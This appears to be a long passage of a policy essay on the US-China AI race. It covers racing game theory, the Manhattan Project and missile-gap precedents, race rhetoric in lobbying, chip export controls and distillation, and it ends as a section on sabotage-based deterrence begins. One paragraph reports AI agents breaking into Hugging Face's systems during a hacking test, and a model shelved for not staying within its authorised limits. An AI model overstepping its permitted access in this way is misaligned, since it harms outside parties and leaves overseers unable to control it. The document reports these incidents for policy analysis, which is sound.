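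Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also begin by granting their opponents' assumptions that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it gives a decisive advantage, that it matters greatly who has that advantage, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. They give three reasons why racing would still be dangerous.

AI could cause a catastrophe in several largely independent ways. It might pursue goals of its own, somebody might misuse it, or a frightened rival might start a war. A series of smaller disruptions could bring down institutions that depend on one another, or people might gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they could not take them back. Teaching AI to do what its developers intend, which researchers call alignment, directly addresses only the first.

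Much of the remedy is social and depends on parliaments passing laws and diplomats negotiating. Both take time, and faster chips do little to speed them up.

The third reason is that racing makes safety research less effective. Much of this research tests whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use if the developer will not stop for fear of falling behind. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

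Advocates of speed reasonably reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, and may soon need their help with the research, so slowing AI down would slow safety research too. If AI systems did most of that research, six months might be enough for work that now takes years. But developers would have to assign the systems to safety research, and a developer in a race has a strong incentive to use them to build the next model instead. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that the team never got its 20%.

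These dangers do not by themselves make restraint the better choice for a state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 2 if both race, then reduce this to 1 to reflect the extra risks. Racing still looks better whatever the rival does, because a state gets 4 rather than 3 by racing when its rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 by racing when its rival races. Their case against racing therefore needs two further claims, that winning is worth less than its advocates think and that a state which races makes its rival more likely to race. They accept that racing might be justified against an opponent that was certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible.

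Rendall and colleagues fear that a race could lead to defeat, war or loss of control of AI, and they consider loss of control the gravest. A race could cause a war by speeding up the automation of weapons and leaving each side unsure of the other's strength. It could cause both countries to lose control of AI by taking time and money away from safety research and making it harder for them to cooperate on it. They think the United States should put safety research ahead of speed because defeat or war might leave a winner, but loss of control would not.

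### If the worse actor wins

The standard reply is that if one side holds back, the other takes the lead. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Anyone who thinks a Chinese victory would mean permanent dictatorship can accept everything in the three papers about the dangers of racing and still prefer to race.

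Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build a lead so that it can "cash in" part of it at the critical moment, slowing down to get safety right while its rivals are still far behind. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports this strategy, because the leading team takes more precautions when its lead is larger.

But in that model, the size of the lead is a matter of luck. In practice a country has to build its lead, and the attempt could make its rival speed up or attack. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes China would not start a war to stop the project. They also say he assumes an American government would want to use its lead for safety, whereas the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. A lead helps only if the government that has it is willing to give some of it up, and that willingness may be rarest among the governments most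 eager to race.

The reply is a strong objection to stopping alone and hoping that others follow, but a much weaker one to measures that preserve the lead. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the United States do safety research on its own and publish the results, because no state gains if a rival loses control of superintelligence. The United States set a precedent during the Cold War when it shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The parallel is imperfect because these links do not make a warhead more powerful, whereas a method that makes AI follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to an army or a secret police force.

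### What companies did under pressure

How AI companies treat their safety promises once they face competitors is a rough test of the models of racing. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This closely resembles the behaviour of the leading team in *Racing to the Precipice*, which takes only the precautions its lead allows. The change is also stronger evidence than a quiet cut in testing would be, because Anthropic gives its competitors' position as the reason in the policy itself.

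OpenAI's conduct later that year suggests the opposite. In July its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it shelved a model it had planned to release in October, which a company in a pure race would not have done. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

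A public failure may have made the danger seem more real, which is the change that favours restraint in the models. But these delays came after something had gone wrong, and they set OpenAI back by weeks or months, far less than the open-ended pause that Anthropic had promised and then withdrew. Companies also have to worry about lawsuits, customers and regulators, so a delay may protect their profits. A government would have fewer such reasons to delay a military project.

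### Two races against rivals who were not running

All of this assumes that a rival is also racing. Twice in the last century, American scientists and officials believed they were in an existential race with a dictatorship that had decided not to compete.

German chemists discovered in 1938 that uranium atoms could split. The physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee from the Nazis, feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb, and in August 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in a letter. The American bomb project that eventually followed cost about 0.4% of US GDP in its most expensive year. But in 1942 the German leadership had decided against a large bomb programme, because it would have taken too long to affect the war and required materials and workers also needed for other weapons.

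The Americans did not know this at the time, and given what they did know, it was reasonable to start the project. Continuing after it had lost its original purpose is harder to defend. In late 1944 Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the project, learned that there was no German bomb to deter, and he resigned. No other scientist left for that reason. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August.

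The second mistake concerned long-range missiles. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In November a panel of experts warned President Eisenhower that the United States was falling behind. American intelligence then predicted that the Soviets would have several hundred missiles by about 1960, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 American intelligence had lowered its estimate of the Soviet force to four missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. Nikita Khrushchev had boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, but he had chosen to build few of that first type.

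Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem as an analyst at the RAND Corporation, thought the new estimate also cast doubt on the belief that Soviet leaders wanted to conquer the world. If they had, they would have used those years to build up their missile force, and they did not. The American build-up may well have encouraged the larger Soviet one later in the 1960s.

Two cases do not show that fears of a race are usually wrong. The Americans, for example, underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. But after the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. It seems to have done so partly because it assumed that the United States was cheating too, although President Nixon had closed the American programme. Again, only one side was racing, and its mistaken fear shows that such fears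 can persist even after a treaty is signed.

Better information about intentions could have prevented or shortened these races. But *Racing to the Precipice* finds that information about how capable each team is can make a race more dangerous. An American intelligence agency that reports only how good Chinese models are may therefore increase the pressure to cut corners. If it also finds out whether Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first, it could show that there is no race. Even that may not stop the work, since almost everyone else stayed on the Manhattan Project when Rotblat left after learning in 1944 that Germany had abandoned its bomb program.

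## How talk of a national race changes policy

Fears of a German bomb and of a Soviet lead in missiles shaped American policy for years, though neither the bomb nor the lead existed. Critics think talk of an AI race with China is having a similar effect now. They usually argue that the story of a race is false, that it brings about the race it describes, and that it benefits the people who tell it.

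Any of these claims could be true without the others. An arms dealer can profit from warning about a real enemy. A false rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run that makes it fail, even if whoever started the rumour gains nothing. And if talk of a race eventually causes one, critics who still call the race a fiction would be giving bad advice.

### What critics would have to show

To show that the story of a national race is false, critics need evidence either that China is not trying to be first or that being first brings no lasting reward. On the public evidence, the Chinese government is probably not currently organising a race to superintelligence. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), argue mainly against a lasting reward. They say AI competition has no finish line, because knowledge leaks through publications, departing staff and theft,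 and each breakthrough shows rivals what to copy. In their view, a country could make a military lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or credibly threatening to annihilate it. They want officials who mean this by "winning" to say so openly.

Arbel and Tokson admit that some technological leads last. Leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have survived for decades because they depend on factories, huge investment and skills that people learn on the job. Arbel and Tokson put AI in a different category, but frontier AI depends on enormous data centres as well as ideas, so it seems to belong partly in both. In May 2026, they also doubted that AI could improve itself fast enough to give its owner a durable advantage. METR later found faster progress at Anthropic, which weakens that doubt a little, although the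 speed-up it measured is too small to produce a permanent lead.

Critics who say that talk of a race is self-fulfilling need to show that China changed its behaviour because of what Americans said. Good evidence would be Chinese officials citing American statements when they argued for more speed or fewer safeguards. Timing alone is not enough, since Beijing may have had other reasons. Critics also have to separate the effect of American statements from the effect of American policies. A ban on selling advanced chips to China would have alarmed Beijing whatever American officials called it, though talk of a race may have made the ban easier to adopt in Washington.

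The criticism that talk of a national race benefits the people who promote it is the easiest to document, because public records show who lobbied, what they asked for and which contracts they won. It is also the easiest to overrate, since a claim can be true whatever the motive of the person making it. Critics who say this talk changed policy also need to give some reason to think the policy would otherwise have been different.

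### From a warning to "a fiction"

Warnings about talk of an AI race began soon after the talk itself. In November 2017, a few months after China announced its national AI plan, two Cambridge researchers wrote *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018). The paper separated the harm that such talk could do by itself from the harm of an actual race. Even if nobody raced, fear could crowd out careful discussion of how to use the technology and lead people to see foreign researchers as enemies. An actual race could also lead developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely.

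Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the story of an AI race reflected real changes, including China's ambitions and companies' competition for a small number of talented researchers. But they wanted researchers to offer other ways of talking about AI, such as describing it as a project in which countries share an interest.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that works mainly on defence, soon gave a similar warning. Its report *Killer Apps* (2019) argues that the idea of an arms race rests on a mistaken view of AI's risks and adds new ones. Governments might rush to deploy unsafe systems because they think everyone else is about to.

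Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further in "The most dangerous fiction", a chapter in a 2026 book on AI. He calls the story of a race to decisive strategic advantage a dangerous fiction that could become self-fulfilling, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Rendall and colleagues cite the same chapter when they suggest that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. If so, a government could join the race without believing that superintelligence is possible.

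*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage arguing that the national race is a "fiction". According to the passage, a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, but the stronger versions of this story come almost entirely from the West. The race to AGI that does exist, it argues, is mostly between American companies.

If American AI companies are racing mainly against each other, Congress could slow them all down with a domestic law, without Beijing's consent. Calling the contest national makes such a law look like surrender. But these companies also have Chinese competitors, so a law that slowed only American companies would put them at some disadvantage.

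Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2018 warning is easier to defend than the later claim that the race is a "fiction", because the warning holds whether or not China is racing. The later claim makes the critics' case depend on a judgement about Chinese intentions that could become wrong within a year.

### Who told the story and what they wanted

"When the chips are down", an April 2026 historical study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how the technology industry has used competition with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. It treats technology companies and investors as power brokers between the United States and China. An article in Transformer, the AI policy publication that Hashim edits, draws heavily on the study. It compares what executives said in hearings, advertisements and policy submissions with the contracts,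 donations and government appointments of the same period.

The story of a national AI race took hold in 2017, after China published its AI plan. That year, according to Transformer, Sam Altman warned US intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI could not keep up without billions of dollars of public money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate about how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, he warned that restricting American work on technology such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

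Defence suppliers used the same argument to ask for more spending. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. The department's annual request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

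OpenAI's submission to the government on the AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every proposal. The company cites beating China as the reason to build data centres faster, increase the government's own use of AI, and loosen copyright restrictions on training data. *AI Arms Race 2.0*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, gives a plausible explanation of the appeal. It calls the merging of economic and security goals in talk of an arms race a "critical asset" for American AI firms, because it wins them the patronage of their own government and perhaps of others.

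This is strong evidence that companies invoked China when they wanted something, but much weaker evidence that doing so worked. The Pentagon would probably have bought more AI anyway as the technology improved. A better test would compare the success rates of requests that mentioned China and similar requests that did not.

Companies and officials have used the idea of a national AI race to support opposite policies. Biden administration officials restricted exports of advanced chips to keep China from reaching AGI first. David Sacks, who became President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that winning meant having the world run on American technology, and that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on Chinese ones. Nvidia, which sells the chips, agreed with him, while Anthropic wanted tighter controls.

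Both sides of the dispute over chips claimed to be beating China, so that goal cannot have settled it. Talk of a race seems to affect which arguments get heard. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

### The fight over state AI laws

The attempt to stop American states from regulating AI is a good test of that remark, because Congress voted on it. It began with SB 1047, a bill California's legislature passed in 2024 that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Transformer reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website urging Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying it singled out the largest and most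 expensive models, whether or not companies used them for anything risky.

Politicians in both parties in Washington then accepted the argument's premise. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Altman, who was testifying, asked for sensible regulation "that does not slow us down".

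That month the House of Representatives passed a huge tax and spending bill by one vote. It contained a clause that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI. The vote is weak evidence of what members thought of the clause. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the clause was there.

Supporters of the moratorium relied heavily on arguments about competition with China. Arbel and Tokson quote the head of a technology trade association, who called the moratorium "important in the race against China", and a lobbyist, who said that "a fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". Advertisements warned against letting China gain the advantage.

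The Senate removed the moratorium in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Cantwell, who wanted to win against China, was a leading opponent of the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who proposed removing it, wanted to protect children online and musicians in her home state, Tennessee, which had passed a law against AI imitations of their voices. Several Republican governors had also objected to losing their powers. Senators could therefore accept that there was a race and still reject a policy that its supporters said was necessary to win it.

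In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration discouraged states from regulating AI. After congressional leaders left a ban on state AI regulation out of the annual defence bill, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that describes the United States as in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws and withhold some broadband funding from states that had them, and he asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state ones.

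An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order threatened states with lawsuits and lost funding instead of imposing the ban on state AI laws that the industry wanted in 2025. California had meanwhile adopted a milder law than SB 1047. The new law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

Companies and investors also used the argument in elections. According to Transformer, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund called Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million. It promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

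In November 2026 Trump said that guardrails on AI could leave the United States in second place. That depends on the kind of guardrail and the size of the American lead. If the lead were four months, a rule that delayed every release by two weeks would reduce it by two weeks and no more, because each new model would be late by the same amount. A rule that slowed American research by a tenth would reduce the lead much more, because the loss would grow over time. If China moved at the old American pace, it would catch up in a little over three years.

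The moratorium on state AI laws would have blocked many that do not delay training runs, such as bans on fake sexual images and rules about using AI to screen job applicants. Chinese companies are also regulated, contrary to a premise of the argument about competition with China. Since 2023, China has required companies to register public chatbots and put them through a security assessment, though its rules are largely about political content.

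The industry has a better argument that doesn't depend on China. Complying with fifty sets of state rules is expensive, and it may be harder for a small company than a large one. That is a reason for Congress to pass one national law, but it doesn't justify blocking state laws for ten years without replacing them.

### Effects on voters and on China

Researchers can test whether race language changes voters' minds by showing it to a random half of the people in a survey. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran roughly this kind of experiment on 2,000 American adults in 2018. One group read that the United States should invest more to stay ahead of China in AI, another read about the dangers of an arms race, a third read an appeal to common humanity, and a fourth read nothing. Everyone then said how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and how much they agreed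 that it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race.

People who had read about the dangers of a race agreed more with cooperation than with military investment. The other groups agreed with both about equally. This suggests that warnings about a race can change opinions at least a little, but the survey was done four years before ChatGPT and did not ask about safety laws. A newer version could tell half the participants that China is racing, then ask everyone about mandatory testing of AI models.

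The evidence that American talk of a race has changed Chinese behaviour is mostly anecdotal. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at one meeting there said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The remark fits the critics' prediction that such talk weakens the people in Beijing who want restraint. But it is one remark at one meeting, and nobody has shown that the talk changed a particular Chinese decision.

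Talk of a race also exposes people in Washington who want to cooperate with China to political attacks. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel about AI regulation with two Chinese scientists, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The head of the Meta-funded American Edge Project claimed that legislators like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Such attacks make it riskier for politicians to find out whether cooperation is possible.

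### The case for the race framing

People who talk about a race can point out that the rivalry exists whatever anyone calls it. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Xi Jinping told a meeting of Chinese leaders in October 2018 to "occup[y] the high ground" in critical AI technologies. His government had set a goal of world leadership in AI before most American politicians were paying attention to it. An official who avoided the word "race" would still have to plan for a well-funded competitor with a large army.

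The framing has also produced policies that many people worried about AI safety wanted. Some of the people behind the chip controls of October 2022 came from that community, including Jason Matheny, who had studied risks to human survival at Oxford before he joined the White House. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, officials in 2021 and 2022 were first concerned about the misuse of advanced AI in general, and then narrowed their concern to China. Fear of China was enough to get such sweeping controls adopted, while fear of what AI might do in anyone's hands probably would not have been. Fear of China also helps to justify spending on the security of AI laboratories, which protects their models from criminals as well.

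Anyone can use the argument that the US is in an AI race with China. People who had used it to win chip controls could not stop others from using it to oppose regulation. The Trump administration kept the language of a race and used it to justify removing the safety reporting rules that Biden had imposed.

Some critics of the race have interests too. Nvidia gains when officials stop worrying that China will reach AGI first, because it can then sell more chips there. The Chinese government would presumably also like Americans to worry less about the race. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links to Anthropic. The same foundation funded CSET and RAND, two research organisations that helped shape Biden's chip policy. If that tie had biased Transformer's article, the article would probably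 be gentle on the policy, and it is not. Readers should still check the critics' motives as carefully as the companies', though neither would prove that somebody is wrong.

### A test for policies

When a policy is called necessary to beat China, readers can ask whether it would still be justified if China were not racing. Alarm over Sputnik led Congress in 1958 to pay for student loans and better science teaching, which were worth having even though the Soviet lead in missiles was imaginary. Protecting advanced models from theft is also worthwhile without a race, since others besides China could steal them.

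The case for other policies depends much more on the race. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, who ordered the armed forces to adopt AI quickly and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Without a rival close behind, there would be little reason to accept weapons that might not do what their operators intend, or to ban state AI laws for ten years with no federal law to replace them.

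A policy that would make no sense without a rival may still be right. Nuclear deterrence is one such policy. But anyone who proposes one should show the public evidence that the rival is racing, and that the policy would do more to keep the country ahead than to speed up the rival.

Critics can reverse the test and ask whether they would still object to a policy if China were racing as fast as it could. Critics who would want mandatory safety tests even then do not need to prove that there is no race.

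## Keeping chips and models from rivals

Denial is slowing a rival down by withholding things it needs. The main example is US controls on selling AI chips to China, which would make much less sense if the two countries were not rivals. Denial does not make the country using it any faster, though more spending on research might, and it does not take away what the rival has already built.

The case for keeping chips from rivals rests on four claims: that a shortage of computing power slows AI development, that the United States and its allies can control the supply, that the benefits of the delay outweigh its drawbacks, and that somebody uses the extra time well. Even a perfectly enforced ban would achieve little if Chinese developers could do just as well with fewer chips.

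### From the first controls to the H200

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips, and to the machines that make them, in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, set limits on how fast a chip could calculate and exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded with the H800, which calculated about as fast as its best chip but exchanged data slowly enough to be sold legally in China. DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1.

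BIS closed that gap in October 2023. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and the weights (trained parameters) of some AI models. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

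Trump then loosened the controls. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip well behind its newest but still useful for training large models. Officials had previously refused such sales by default. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they now consider each application on its merits, subject to several conditions. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers, and American orders come first. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

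An independent laboratory must also test samples of the chips in the United States. Chips made abroad therefore pass through the country on their way to China and would presumably incur a 25% tariff on entry, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026).

BIS justified the change by the need to maintain American technological superiority, which is also the usual reason for restricting sales.

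From December 2025 to May 2026 the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 chips to Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million requested. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports these figures from a congressional committee's documents. But many of these chips may never have reached mainland China. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, because the Chinese government wanted companies to use domestic chips. By November Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China and had not explained why.

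### The rule of 16 November 2026

A Chinese company that could not buy the best American chips could still rent them in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers. This appeared legal, although BIS now says a 2023 rule already prohibited some of it.

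On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule, effective three days later, that requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide more than a certain amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. National Law Review calculates that 758 H200s, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s, would exceed the threshold. The announcement (BIS, 2026) uses the term "super intelligence" chips for AI chips in general.

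Suppliers cannot avoid the requirement by not asking about a data centre's customers. If a data centre will not provide enough information about them, BIS presumes that the supplier knows some are Chinese, unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that dealers will send them on to China. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor.

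For a Chinese company, the position in early December 2026 is roughly this:

| What the company wants | US policy |
|---|---|
| H200s for use in China | Case-by-case licence, with a cap on volume |
| Newer chips, such as the B300 | Presumption of refusal |
| To rent a large number of chips in a third country | The data centre's supplier needs a licence, case by case |
| To rent chips in the United States | Outside the November rule |
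| To have a foreign factory make chips that it designed | Stricter licensing since November |

The gap for data centres in the United States is less odd than it looks, because American officials have much more power over a data centre in Texas than over one in Malaysia. They can inspect the one in Texas and order it to cut off a customer.

### China's response

China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. A week later, after Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen, it did not use one of its strongest countermeasures.

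China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, in retaliation for earlier chip controls, and suspended the ban a year later as part of a trade truce. On 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension, but only until 27 January 2027. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes the China specialist Bonnie Glaser, who points out that exporters still need licences and cannot legally sell to American military users. Beijing can therefore wait to see how strictly the United States enforces its rule.

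### From chips to models

Chip controls limit the models a rival can build, but the rival may not need to build its own if it can use or copy an American one. In June 2026 the US government temporarily suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

Cutting off access to a model works immediately, whereas a ban on chip sales leaves the rival with all the chips it already has. But a ban on foreign users also affects friendly countries. A German manufacturer that depends on an American model has to worry that Washington might cut off its access, which nobody can do if the manufacturer runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers.

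The AI Diffusion Rule included an export control specifically for model weights. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS removed it in November, in the same rule that tightened the controls on chips. Weights matter most if someone steals them or a developer publishes them, and a licence requirement would not prevent theft.

Distillation trains one model on another's answers, so it does not require the original model's weights. The copy can learn useful behaviour without the expensive trial and error that produced the original. It seldom matches the original at everything, and its developer still needs a capable model to start from.

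American accusations of distillation began soon after DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said in January 2025 that there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, and a House committee made a similar accusation that April. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Such accounts are hard to spot because that is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks.

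DeepSeek's researchers have denied that R1 learned by copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models. They said in material published with their 2025 paper in *Nature* that R1's underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by AI. The evidence for deliberate copying comes largely from the private records of American companies that compete with the ones they accuse.

Developers can try to prevent distillation by hiding a model's reasoning, blocking suspicious accounts and refusing Chinese customers. Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership in September 2025. But the only sure way to prevent distillation is to keep the model private, which means giving up the revenue from selling access.

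### Does a shortage of chips slow China down?

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He had little reason to exaggerate the success of American policy. The demand for 3.4 million chips and Chinese companies' efforts to rent more abroad also suggest that computing power is a real constraint.

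How much a chip shortage delays a developer depends partly on how quickly developers learn to train equally good models with less computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that, up to 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model of a given quality halved about every eight months. If that rate still held, a developer with half as much computing power as its rival would reach the same quality about eight months later, and one with a quarter as much would reach it about sixteen months later.

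This calculation assumes that both developers discover improvements at the same pace and neither copies the other. DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1 by about four months, even though American companies had far more chips. So copying may have made up for much of the shortage, or this kind of model may have needed less computing power than people expected. Faster AI research would weaken chip controls further. If the required computing power halved every four months, a developer with half as many chips would be only four months behind.

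A country that copies a method still needs chips to use it. Chip controls may therefore do more to limit how widely China can use AI than to delay its best model. That limit matters much more if national power comes from widespread use of AI than if it comes from developing transformative AI first.

### Can the United States control the supply?

The market for AI chips is concentrated enough for export controls to have a large effect, but smuggling weakens them. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

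Renting chips abroad may give China much more computing power than smuggling does. *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that at the end of 2027 China will be renting nearly a third of its advanced computing power abroad and getting 7% from smuggled chips. If the November rule removed a third of China's computing power and nothing replaced it, the eight-month rate would imply a delay of a little under five months. That is probably close to the most the rule could achieve, since BIS may grant some licences and China could let in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

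Washington has the least control over the chips that China makes itself. Chinese factories have had to make advanced chips without extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, because the Dutch government has not let ASML sell them to China. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 of them that year. Output has presumably grown since, and Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked. Still, the H200s in Hong Kong amount to three times his figure.

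### Is the delay worth the cost?

Supporters say the controls have delayed Chinese AI. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the new rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race". The United States has a large lead in computing power. DeepSeek's success weakens the supporters' case less than it seems to, because the company trained V3 on chips that regulators had carelessly left legal under the first controls. Stricter rules from the start might have delayed it. But nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without controls, so the size of the delay is a guess.

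Critics say the controls gave China a reason to replace American technology. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has long argued that shutting out American chipmakers helps their Chinese competitors. He has an obvious interest, but his argument is plausible because a Chinese company that could buy the best Nvidia chips would have little reason to buy worse ones from Huawei and help it improve them. The Chinese government already wanted its own chip industry and had been subsidising it since at least 2014, but the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers.

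The H200 episode supports the critics' account of the past but weakens their case for resuming sales. When the United States offered the chips again, China restricted them to protect its own industry, so renewed sales may not bring back the old dependence. American policy has also changed direction several times since 2022. These reversals may combine the disadvantages of both approaches, because each new restriction encourages Chinese companies to switch to domestic chips, and each relaxation gives them American ones in the meantime.

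The controls have also intensified the rivalry. China imposed its mineral ban in direct response. According to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), Chinese export controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. The direct commercial cost looks smaller. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* puts H200 sales to China at $2.4 billion in the three months to October, about 2.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. But both governments were restricting sales by then, so the figure is a poor guide to what Nvidia could have earned in an open market.

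Almost any delay is valuable if a small lead can become permanent. Otherwise, to justify these drawbacks, a delay of five or even sixteen months has to serve some other purpose, such as giving researchers longer to make AI safe.

Nothing currently ensures that American AI developers will use the time gained from chip controls for safety work. Anthropic says it would pause for safety only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, which include OpenAI and Google. Chip controls can put all three companies further ahead of China, but not further ahead of each other. Congress would have to slow all the American developers together to turn the time gained into safety work.

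## Deterring a rival by threatening its AI projects

Chip controls slow a rival down but leave what it already has intact. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (of Scale AI) described a more forceful approach in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a state trying to build superintelligence on its own should expect other states to sabotage the project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other even after being struck first.

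### How MAIM would work

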